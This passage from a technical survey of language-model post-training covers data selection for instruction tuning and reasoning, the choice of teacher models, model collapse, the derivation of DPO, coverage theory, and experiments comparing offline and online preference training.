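However, none of these experiments measured mathematics, coding or factual knowledge. Those abilities can improve without raising a helpfulness score, so the evidence for the hypothesis is much stronger for style than for ability.

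### Throwing away most of Alpaca

Writing even 1,000 good examples by hand is slow. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead used ChatGPT to select good examples from an existing dataset. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 answers from 0 to 5, and the team kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They then trained LLaMA on these examples with Alpaca's training script. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 14 minutes on four GPUs, compared with 80 minutes on the full dataset.

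On all four sets of test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained on the smaller, filtered dataset. GPT-4 tends to favor an answer because of its position, so the team showed it each pair in both orders. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts. The model trained on the filtered data won 63 times, lost 33 and tied 64.

A model trained on 9,000 random Alpaca examples did clearly worse than one trained on the filtered 9,000, so the improvement did not come from shrinking the set. The model also got worse when the team cut the filtered set to 6,000 or 3,000 examples, so having more good examples still helped.

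The filtered set has a less clear advantage on benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.9% with 9,000 random examples, 38.8% with the filtered set and 40.9% with all 52,002. The 13-billion-parameter model's scores followed the same order. On three other benchmarks, models trained on the filtered set scored only slightly higher than those trained on the full one. On the coding test HumanEval, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model's lead was about one problem out of 164. Training on the discarded examples led to answers that judges rated lower, but it may have helped the model on knowledge questions.

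### One thousand reasoning problems

By 2025 interest had moved to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, asked whether 1,000 examples would be enough to train these too. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Gemini model write the working and answer to each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that a 7- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could already solve, then chose 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favoring questions with long working.

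Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 chosen examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours. Its score on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop made it reason for longer and raised the score to 56.7%.

The selection seems to have mattered. Choosing 1,000 examples at random, only for length, or only for diversity gave AIME scores around 30% lower on average. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000. But AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about nine points. The test can detect the jump from 8 problems solved to 15, but it could easily miss a moderate benefit from the larger set.

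*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result as a sign that reasoning ability is already latent in the pretrained weights. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) agrees that much of what alignment adds after pretraining is stylistic, but argues that reasoning may not be so superficial. The s1 result also can't be attributed to pretraining alone, because the team trained on its 1,000 examples starting from a model that Alibaba had already post-trained.

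DeepSeek trained a model of the same size on 800,000 reasoning examples, also without reinforcement learning, and it did better than the model trained on 1,000, scoring 72.6% on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues say it is an open question whether 1,000 examples could match that score.

### Where more data kept helping

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on reasoning data. In each, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They changed one step of the data pipeline at a time and kept the option that worked best before moving to the next step.

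The source of the questions made a large difference, with the best source of coding questions averaging 17 points higher than the worst. Mixing many sources lowered the score, from 41.3 with the two best coding sources to 36.4 with the best sixteen. Selecting questions that a language model rated as hard or answered at length also helped. Generating 16 answers to each question with the teacher model worked about as well as collecting more questions, which makes it easy to enlarge a dataset.

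The team then built a set of 1.2 million examples. The table shows the same student's scores before training, after training on 100,000 examples, and after training on all 1.2 million. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and MATH500 has 500 competition math problems of mixed difficulty.

| Test | Before | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% |
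| LiveCodeBench | 36.2% | 43.7% | 64.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6% | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| MATH500 | 70.8% | 89.0% | 90.0% |

Training on twelve times as much data raised the student's score by 21 points in programming but by only one point on MATH500, where it was already near the maximum. On a multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the student's score fell from 12.7% to 10.2% after the full training.

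In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments for agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by running commands. Each training example is a *trajectory*, a record of the task, the teacher's commands and the computer's output. The team compared 95 sources of tasks. Each experiment used 10,000 trajectories and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and took 160 GPU-hours. Students trained on the best source fixed 32.3% of a sample of 100 real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while those trained on the worst fixed none. A source labeled as naive Self-Instruct came seventeenth.

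After finding a good recipe, they tried two ways of enlarging the training set for a 32-billion-parameter student. They first collected more trajectories for the same tasks, but performance stopped improving between 31,600 and 100,000 examples. One of their four sources, a forum about the cryptocurrency platform Tezos, had only 997 different questions, so the data was repetitive. They then had a language model rewrite those 997 questions into more than 21,000 versions. With the new wordings, going from 31,600 to 100,000 examples added 7.7 points on the SWE-bench sample and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The second approach also assigned more trajectories to harder tasks, so the new wordings may not account for the whole gain.

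In the 10,000-example experiments, by contrast, no kind of rewriting reliably improved on the original tasks. Methods such as Evol-Instruct may therefore be more useful to builders who have run out of questions than to those who still have plenty.

### How both findings can hold

Much of the difference between these results comes from what was measured. LIMA's flat curve shows helpfulness as graded by ChatGPT, and a model can learn a helpful tone from a few examples. The OpenThoughts curves show performance on problems with right and wrong answers. AlpaGasus reports both patterns in one experiment, since judges preferred the model trained on less data, while the model trained on more data scored higher on MMLU.

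The student's existing ability also matters. Guha and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 of their examples, and its MATH500 score rose by 40.6 points, compared with 18.4 for Qwen, which had started much higher. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues used a student more than four times the size of the one in OpenThoughts, and it could already solve 84% of MATH500. Such a model needs to learn less from a small dataset, so the s1 results are probably too optimistic a guide for someone tuning a weaker model.

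The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much material a student model has to learn from. LIMA's 1,000 examples total about 750,000 tokens, while the 12,000 examples in one OpenThoughts experiment averaged 11,600 tokens each, or about 139 million in total. When the team removed the passages in which the teacher model expressed doubt and rechecked its work, the average length dropped to 328 tokens. The student's average score on four tests fell from 51.4% to 26.3%, so it had evidently learned much from the removed passages.

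This may also explain why papers disagree about whether filtering out wrong answers helps. Filtering for accuracy helped in AlpaGasus, but in OpenThoughts no method of filtering answers was clearly worth the loss of data. For mathematics, having a GPT model verify the answers gave an average of 40.0, while dropping answers at random gave 41.6. In s1, only 53.6% of the training answers were correct. An Alpaca answer is often only a sentence or two, so if it is wrong there is little else to learn from it, whereas a long solution with a mistake at the end still contains many sound steps. The student's size may matter too. In an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, checking the answers helped a 32-billion-parameter student and hurt a 7-billion-parameter one.

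### Stronger models are not always better teachers

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested whether answers from stronger models make better training data, using twenty teacher models and five base models. Larger or stronger teachers did not reliably produce better students, a result they call the "Larger Models' Paradox". They think the usual ways of choosing a teacher fail because they ignore how well the teacher suits the student. Their own measure, which accounts for this, outperformed almost all the alternatives.

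OpenThoughts shows that a stronger model can be a worse teacher. Students trained on QwQ-32B's answers scored higher on average than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, by 1.9 points when the questions were about code and 2.6 points when they were about mathematics. Yet R1 itself beats the smaller QwQ-32B by 9 points on the programming test CodeElo, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions.

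The team also retrained on s1's 1,000 questions with answers from different teachers. The student scored 63.6% on GPQA Diamond with R1's answers, 59.6% with Gemini's and 51.5% with Claude 3.7's. Claude's answers produced the weakest student even though Claude itself scored about 76% on that test with a large enough reasoning budget, slightly above the 71.5% that Muennighoff and colleagues list for R1.

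Raoof and colleagues found the largest mismatch between teacher and student performance. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of their five candidate teachers on the agent tests but produced the weakest students.

| Teacher | Student's score on the SWE-bench sample | Student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3% | 8.2% |
| GLM 5 | 33.0% | 7.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 28.0% | 8.6% |
| GLM 4.6 | 26.0% | 6.4% |
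| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | 3.8% |

They picked GLM 4.7. Codex was clearly last, but the top three were close enough that another set of tests might have changed their order.

The cause is uncertain. A very capable agent may finish a task in a few commands and leave the student little to imitate. Another of the team's experiments fits this idea. A student trained on trajectories with at least five turns averaged 18.0%, while one trained on a random selection averaged 14.5%, with about 145 million tokens in each set. OpenAI also hides most of its models' reasoning from customers, so Codex's students may have seen the commands without the reasoning behind them. Neither explanation would account for Claude's poor result, because its reasoning was visible. The safest course for a builder is to train a student on a few thousand answers from each candidate teacher and compare the students.

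### Luck, settings and narrow tests

In an experiment with 95 candidates, one will come first even if many are equally good, and the winner probably owes some of its score to luck. When Raoof and colleagues trained on the top source again in their next experiment, its scores on the three tests fell from 32.3% to 30.7%, from 17.6% to 14.8% and from 6.4% to 4.5%. The gap between the best and worst sources is far too big to be luck, but the order of the top few is unreliable. Because they kept the winner at each step, they also left most of the possible combinations untested.

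Training settings can decide a close comparison. Chen and colleagues trained for the same number of passes over the small and large sets, so the model trained on all of Alpaca received over five times as many updates. This keeps the settings constant, but the best settings for 9,000 examples may not be the best for 52,000. Zhou and colleagues chose when to stop training LIMA by reading its answers to 50 practice prompts. If they did not choose the stopping point for the Alpaca version in the same way, some of LIMA's lead came from the tuning. Guha and colleagues searched for suitable settings at each size and ended up with 13 passes over the smallest sets and 5 over the largest. This is fairer, but their curves reflect the settings as well as the data.

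Rankings may not carry over to another kind of training either. Pymethods2test, a collection of short Python problems, ranked 85th of Raoof and colleagues' 95 sources for imitation. When they used it for reinforcement learning, it ranked first of eight, and SWE-smith, which had ranked first for imitation, came sixth. The model in the reinforcement learning runs had already trained on SWE-smith trajectories, so it perhaps had little left to learn from that source.

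The experiments also cover a narrow range of models and tests. OpenThoughts relies almost entirely on Qwen models, with one check on Llama, and OpenThoughts-Agent uses only Qwen3. Both projects chose their data by scores in mathematics, science, code or computer tasks, so their results provide little evidence about which data makes an assistant honest, pleasant to use or good at writing.

### Training again and again on a model's own output

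A builder who cannot pay for a teacher model might repeatedly train the student model on data it generated itself. Researchers have long worried that this leads to *model collapse*, in which each generation of the model loses some of the variety of the original data and passes its errors on to the next.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this over five rounds with five chat models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote new questions, and gpt-5-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, checked and standardized the answers. The team then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the original human data and all the new examples collected so far. They measured accuracy on GSM8K, MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

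With questions generated by Self-Instruct, all five models ended above their starting averages but 0.5 to 0.9 points below their averages with the human data alone. Llama 3 8B, for instance, averaged 43.5% at the start, 44.6% with human data, and 43.9% after five rounds of adding its own questions.

To see what had degraded, the team borrowed a model from educational testing called DINA. It assumes that the chance of solving a problem is

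$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-s)^{\eta}\, g^{\,1-\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is 1 if the test-taker has every skill that the problem needs and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the chance of a careless slip and $g$ the chance of a lucky guess. If $s$ is 0.1 and $g$ is 0.2, someone with all the skills succeeds 90% of the time and someone who lacks even one succeeds 20% of the time. Working backward from many right and wrong answers gives an estimate of which skills are missing.

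On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B had improved at some skills it was already good at, such as problems about data and money, but had become worse at some of its weak ones, including algebra and scheduling. A model that writes its own questions without guidance tends to write the kind it can already answer, so it trains on what it already does well. An average score can almost completely hide this uneven change. The skill estimates are rough because a language model labeled the skills each problem needed and no expert checked the labels.

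Keeping the human data in every round prevented a severe collapse, as earlier research had suggested it would. To get actual improvement, Luo and colleagues developed a method called KITE. It uses the DINA estimates to request questions about the model's weak skills, and it makes the wording less predictable by changing the probability $q(v)$ of each possible next token $v$ to

$$q'(v) \propto q(v)\, r(v)^{\alpha}$$

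where $r(v)$ is the token's rank, 1 for the most likely. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$ these become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the model strays more often from its favorite phrases. KITE then has the model answer each new question several times and compares the meanings of the answers. If they all agree, the question is probably too easy, or the model is confidently wrong. If they are all over the place, it is probably too hard. KITE keeps the questions in between.

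All five models scored higher with KITE than with human data, by 0.7 to 1.0 points on average. Aiming at weak skills mattered most. Without that step, Llama 3 8B averaged 43.2%, slightly below its starting score, compared with 45.2% for the full method. The team continued with the 3-billion-parameter Llama for nine rounds, and the model's scores kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts.

The decline was clearer on ordinary text. When Llama 3 8B was trained repeatedly on its own output, sampled at a high temperature for variety, it became steadily worse at predicting real Wikipedia text over five generations. Its performance stayed stable with KITE's sampling method.

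These gains are small, some close to zero. On GPQA, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen beats the human-data version by one question out of 198. The models also relied on gpt-5-mini, which supplied the checked answers in every round. Luo and colleagues describe their work as a study of self-written questions, and a builder with no stronger model to check the answers should expect worse results.

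## Offline and online training in theory

Most of the datasets described so far are for offline training. Online training costs more, because the builder has to run the model and usually a judge at every step. In theory, both approaches can lead to the same model, but theorists have found several reasons why they may not in practice.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

Preference training looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after instruction tuning. For a prompt $x$, the quantity to maximize is

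$$E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. This is InstructGPT's objective without the extra next-token term. Writing out the KL divergence puts everything under one average:

$$E_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Now take the reference and multiply each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so that better answers gain at the expense of worse ones:

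$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the average gives

$$-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

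Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because there are far too many possible answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. They took the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

They also assumed, as OpenAI had for its reward model, that the probability of a judge preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so $\beta \ln Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction:

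$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and asking it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

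The original objective is an average over $y\sim\pi$, so estimating it requires new answers from the current policy. The DPO loss is an average over the stored dataset $D$. DPO needs no sampling because it uses the formula for the optimum instead of searching for it, so training requires only the probabilities that two models assign to stored answers. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

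### An answer that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The dataset compares only A with B, judges prefer A two times out of three, and $\beta$ is 1. The DPO loss is then lowest when the policy doubles the ratio of A to B, from 2 to 4. Two very different policies do this:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from reference |
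|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.637 | 0.04 |
| Policy 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.637 | 1.76 |

Policy 1 would be optimal if C's reward were 0.18 below A's, and policy 2 would be optimal if it were 4.2 above A's. We can't tell from the data which is true. An online learner would generate C about one time in ten at the start, and a judge would score it. If the policy began drifting toward C, the judge would score C more often, and the scores would show sooner whether C was any good.

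Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this problem into conditions on the data. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that the compared answers came from. *Global coverage* requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

In the example $\mu$ gives C a probability of zero, so any policy that ever writes C breaks the condition. *Local coverage* asks for such a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. (In their proofs $\mu$ is the reference policy itself.)

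Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. In their counterexample, the reference never produces the third answer, yet a policy can fit the preferences almost perfectly and still put some probability on that answer, which makes its KL divergence from the reference infinite. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only local coverage if the model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, because the resulting policy's KL divergence is then at most $2R'/\beta$. With scores between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ in the example, the divergence could not exceed 1, which rules out policy 2. This holds even if the reward model was never trained on C and its score for C is extrapolated.

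In a real network the answers also share parameters, so training on A and B changes the probability of C. DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, and Song and colleagues show that this can be useful. They describe three equally likely answers by two features, with values (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If judges prefer the middle answer to the first, training moves weight to the second feature. With feature weights of 0 and 2, for example, the probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the third answer gains probability although no one judged it. This is an improvement if judges like the second feature, but a mistake if they preferred the middle answer for another reason.

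Their remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from new answers that nobody has to judge. On a summarization task, it cut the KL divergence of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 69 to 49, though its summaries still won less often than PPO's.

### How errors add up over a long answer

Exposure bias is also a coverage problem, because a student that trains only on its teacher's answers never encounters its own mistakes during training. If the student has an independent 0.1% chance of making a mistake on each token, its chance of generating 1,000 tokens without a mistake is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. For a 5,000-token chain of reasoning, the chance is under 1%.

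How much harm a slip does depends on what the student does next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bounds, which come from robotics and games. Let $J$ be the total cost of a task with $T$ steps, where each step costs at most 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the student's error rate in situations that the expert would reach. Then

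$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The student makes a first error in at most $T\epsilon$ of its attempts, and each error may spoil all the steps that follow. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 1,000 errors, which allows every step to be wrong. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which a model that is wrong 0.1% of the time when it sees the correct previous output makes, by their formula, about 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps when it has to rely on its own previous output.

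The bound is better if $\epsilon$ is the student's error rate in the situations it reaches by itself:

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. If $u$ is 5, the extra cost in the example is at most 5. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims for this kind of guarantee. The student acts, the expert records what it would have done in each situation the student reached, and the student retrains on all the data collected so far. But if no one can recover from a mistake, $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. This is a concern for language models, which can't delete a token they have written, although a reasoning model can write that it made an error and start again.

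### When imitation escapes the bad bound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic bound owes much to how the older analysis counted errors. The instruction-tuning loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, so the student is learning the distribution of whole answers. For an expert that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $J$ now stands for reward:

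$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{student}) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$R$ is the highest possible reward for an answer, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student could learn, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length of the answer does not appear in the bound. The student and the expert write the same text until they first disagree, so a disagreement is equally likely whichever of them is writing, and any mistakes after that can reduce the reward by at most $R$.

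The theorem implies that a given number of long demonstrations should bring the error rate per token lower than the same number of short ones. This is consistent with the 37%, because a student that errs on 0.1% of tokens will still make a mistake somewhere in most long answers.

This result holds under three conditions. The student must be able to match the expert exactly, it must use the same parameters at every position (as language models do), and the total reward must not grow with length, as when a grader marks a solution right or wrong. Foster and colleagues also prove that without further assumptions no online method can improve on this result for every problem. When the expert varies its answers, the error shrinks more slowly, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, but online training again has no general advantage.

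In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, imitation got no worse as the task got longer. It did get worse with length when the task was to close a series of brackets in the right order, apparently because longer series required a more complex expert.

On a small budget, the condition that the student can match the expert is the most likely to fail. A student of a few billion parameters usually can't reproduce a teacher many times its size, and more data won't change that. Foster and colleagues note that the harm from such a mismatch can grow with sequence length. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the harm grew strongly with length in control tasks where the student could not match the expert, and less strongly with DAgger. Its comparison with Foster and colleagues' results suggests that the mismatch matters more than a shortage of demonstrations.

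The theorem also doesn't apply when the teacher is noisy. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert that makes a random error on a fraction $\eta$ of its tokens, and a student that should do as well as the expert would without those errors. If $\eta$ is 1%, only about one in 23,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens is free of errors. They prove that the number of demonstrations needed offline grows exponentially with length, even if the student knows how the noise works. If the student can ask the noisy expert about each step of its own attempts, the number grows at most polynomially.

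In tests on grade-school math, online training clearly did better than offline training when the teacher was sampled at a temperature of 4, which makes its choices very erratic. At the ordinary temperature of 1, offline training was about as good. Few builders would sample a teacher at such a high temperature, so the practical advantage of online training is probably much smaller than the exponential result suggests.

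### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. *Forward* KL takes the average over the teacher's answers, and *reverse* KL over the student's:

$$\text{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = E_{y\sim p_T}\left[\ln\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}\right] \qquad \text{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = E_{y\sim p_S}\left[\ln\frac{p_S(y)}{p_T(y)}\right]$$

In forward KL, the student appears only in the term $-E_{y\sim p_T}[\ln p_S(y)]$, which is the instruction-tuning loss on the teacher's answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) shows that this equivalence holds for both single tokens and whole answers. Other methods that fit a model to a fixed set of texts in the same way also minimize forward KL, including those that train it to write answers that match written feedback. Minimizing reverse KL requires answers sampled from the student, so the training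 has to be online. The penalty in preference training is also a reverse KL.

The directions disagree when the student can't match the teacher. Suppose a teacher writes in American spelling 49% of the time, in British spelling 49% of the time, and mixes the two in the remaining 2%. A weak student can't keep them apart and has to choose between these compromises:

| Student | American | Mixed | British | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
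|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Picks one | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favors the student that spreads out its answers, because it heavily penalizes missing something the teacher often does. But a third of this student's answers are of a kind the teacher hardly ever writes. Reverse KL favors the student that sticks to one style and writes it properly.

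*MiniLLM* (2023) argues for reverse KL in distillation on the grounds that low-quality text is worse than a lack of variety. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) found in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* that the best divergence depends on the task and that moving toward reverse KL made the outputs less diverse. Forward and reverse KL would give the same result with a large enough student and perfect optimization, but *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these assumptions rarely hold.

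### On-policy distillation

The standard objective of *on-policy distillation*, the method Xiaomi used to merge its specialists, is to minimize the reverse KL between student and teacher at each position $t$ of the student's own answers, as *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives it:

$$E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

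Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far. In practice, the reward for each token can be $\ln\pi_T - \ln\pi_\theta$. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is $-\ln 50$, or about $-3.9$.

Agarwal and colleagues also allowed other measures, including forward KL at each token of the student's answers. The source of the text and the direction of the KL are therefore separate choices, although most recent work combines the student's text with reverse KL.

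*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares on-policy distillation to having a chess coach grade each of your moves. Reinforcement learning is like finding out only whether you won, and ordinary distillation is like watching a grandmaster reach positions you never will. In one example, a small Qwen model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The larger teacher model gave low scores to the phrases that led the student to its wrong answer, but not to the answer itself, which followed naturally from the preceding text.

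The method saves compute because the teacher only has to process the student's answer, not generate one. But the builder needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens, which rules out a teacher whose provider returns only text. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that the teacher's guidance weakens late in long student answers, which is where protection against accumulated errors matters most.

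### Why online training helps when the data are the same

A teacher that grades new answers adds information to the training, but a reward model adds none, because it was trained on the same stored preferences that DPO would use. A policy trained on the reward model's scores can't learn more about the judges than those preferences contain. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training a reward model first should help at all.

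They first prove that offline and online training lead to the same policy in an ideal case, where the policy and the reward model can express exactly the same reward functions and training always finds the true optimum. This holds however good or bad the coverage is. Song and colleagues reached a different result because they limited the reward model's scores, while the reward implicit in a DPO policy has no limit.

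Swamy and colleagues then came as close to this ideal case as they could in an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same network and were trained on the same preference pairs. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. Online training performed better than offline training, even though both used the same loss and settings.

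Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so its advantage over offline training did not come simply from having more samples. Poor coverage can't fully explain the advantage either, since both methods had the same KL regularization, and adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO, as in HyPO, does not completely close the gap.

They favor the explanation that judging is easier than writing. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If good summaries are easy to recognize, a few thousand comparisons may be enough to learn a simple and accurate reward model. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies and can end up with one that fits the data but makes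 little sense elsewhere. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

If they are right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, which they tested in two cases. For two-word summaries, which need little planning, online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In the second case, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures each summary's word overlap with one written by a person. Judging then requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement in this case.

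Both results fit the explanation, but they also have simpler readings. Two words leave little room for any method to improve, and a reward model that has to predict the wording of an unseen summary may be inaccurate. If the explanation is right, the gap should close once there are enough comparisons to learn the policy directly. The gap stayed about the same as Swamy and colleagues increased the data, but they conclude that even the full dataset was too small.

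## Experiments comparing offline and online training

Fair comparisons of offline and online training are hard to design because the usual online methods also differ from DPO in their loss, settings and computing needs.

### Changing only the source of the answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss for both kinds of training. This loss, called IPO, is a close relative of DPO. Both depend on how far the policy has shifted toward the preferred answer since training began:

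$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

DPO minimizes $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. IPO minimizes $(\beta\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, which is lowest at $\Delta = 1/(2\beta)$. With the team's default $\beta$ of 0.1, that minimum is at $\Delta = 5$, so IPO should increase the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's by a factor of about 150, and no further.

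The offline runs used pairs from a stored dataset. In the online runs, the current policy generated two new answers to each prompt, and a preference model trained on the same stored dataset picked the better one.

A "golden" model with 11 billion parameters replaced human judges. It relabeled the stored pairs before training and compared each policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline afterward. The policies and the preference model each had 770 million parameters. The four tasks came from OpenAI's summarization data, two Anthropic datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers.

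As the policies moved away from the starting model, their win rates first rose and then fell, because they were fitting an imperfect substitute for the golden model's judgment. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often. Their best results also beat the best offline results on all four tasks, by a wide margin for summarization and helpfulness and a smaller one for the other two. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap, since the team tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for them but used only one configuration for the online runs.

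### Five possible explanations

An online run produces a greater variety of answers than a stored dataset contains. To test whether this explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. On Chatbot Arena the new policy came close to the online one, but on the other tasks it was little better than ordinary offline training. Training on the saved pairs in their original order repeats the online run almost exactly, so the order must matter. A pair seems to help most while the policy is still likely to generate such answers itself. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that slightly outdated answers are good enough.

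The stored answers might also have been too poor. To test this, the team had a fully trained online policy write both answers in each pair and the golden model label them. Offline training on these much better answers barely improved on the starting model. Pairs worked better when one answer came from the starting model and the other from a partly trained policy. The answers' similarity to the starting model's output apparently mattered more than their quality. The original dataset was hard to beat for the same reason, since the starting model had learned from its answers during instruction tuning.

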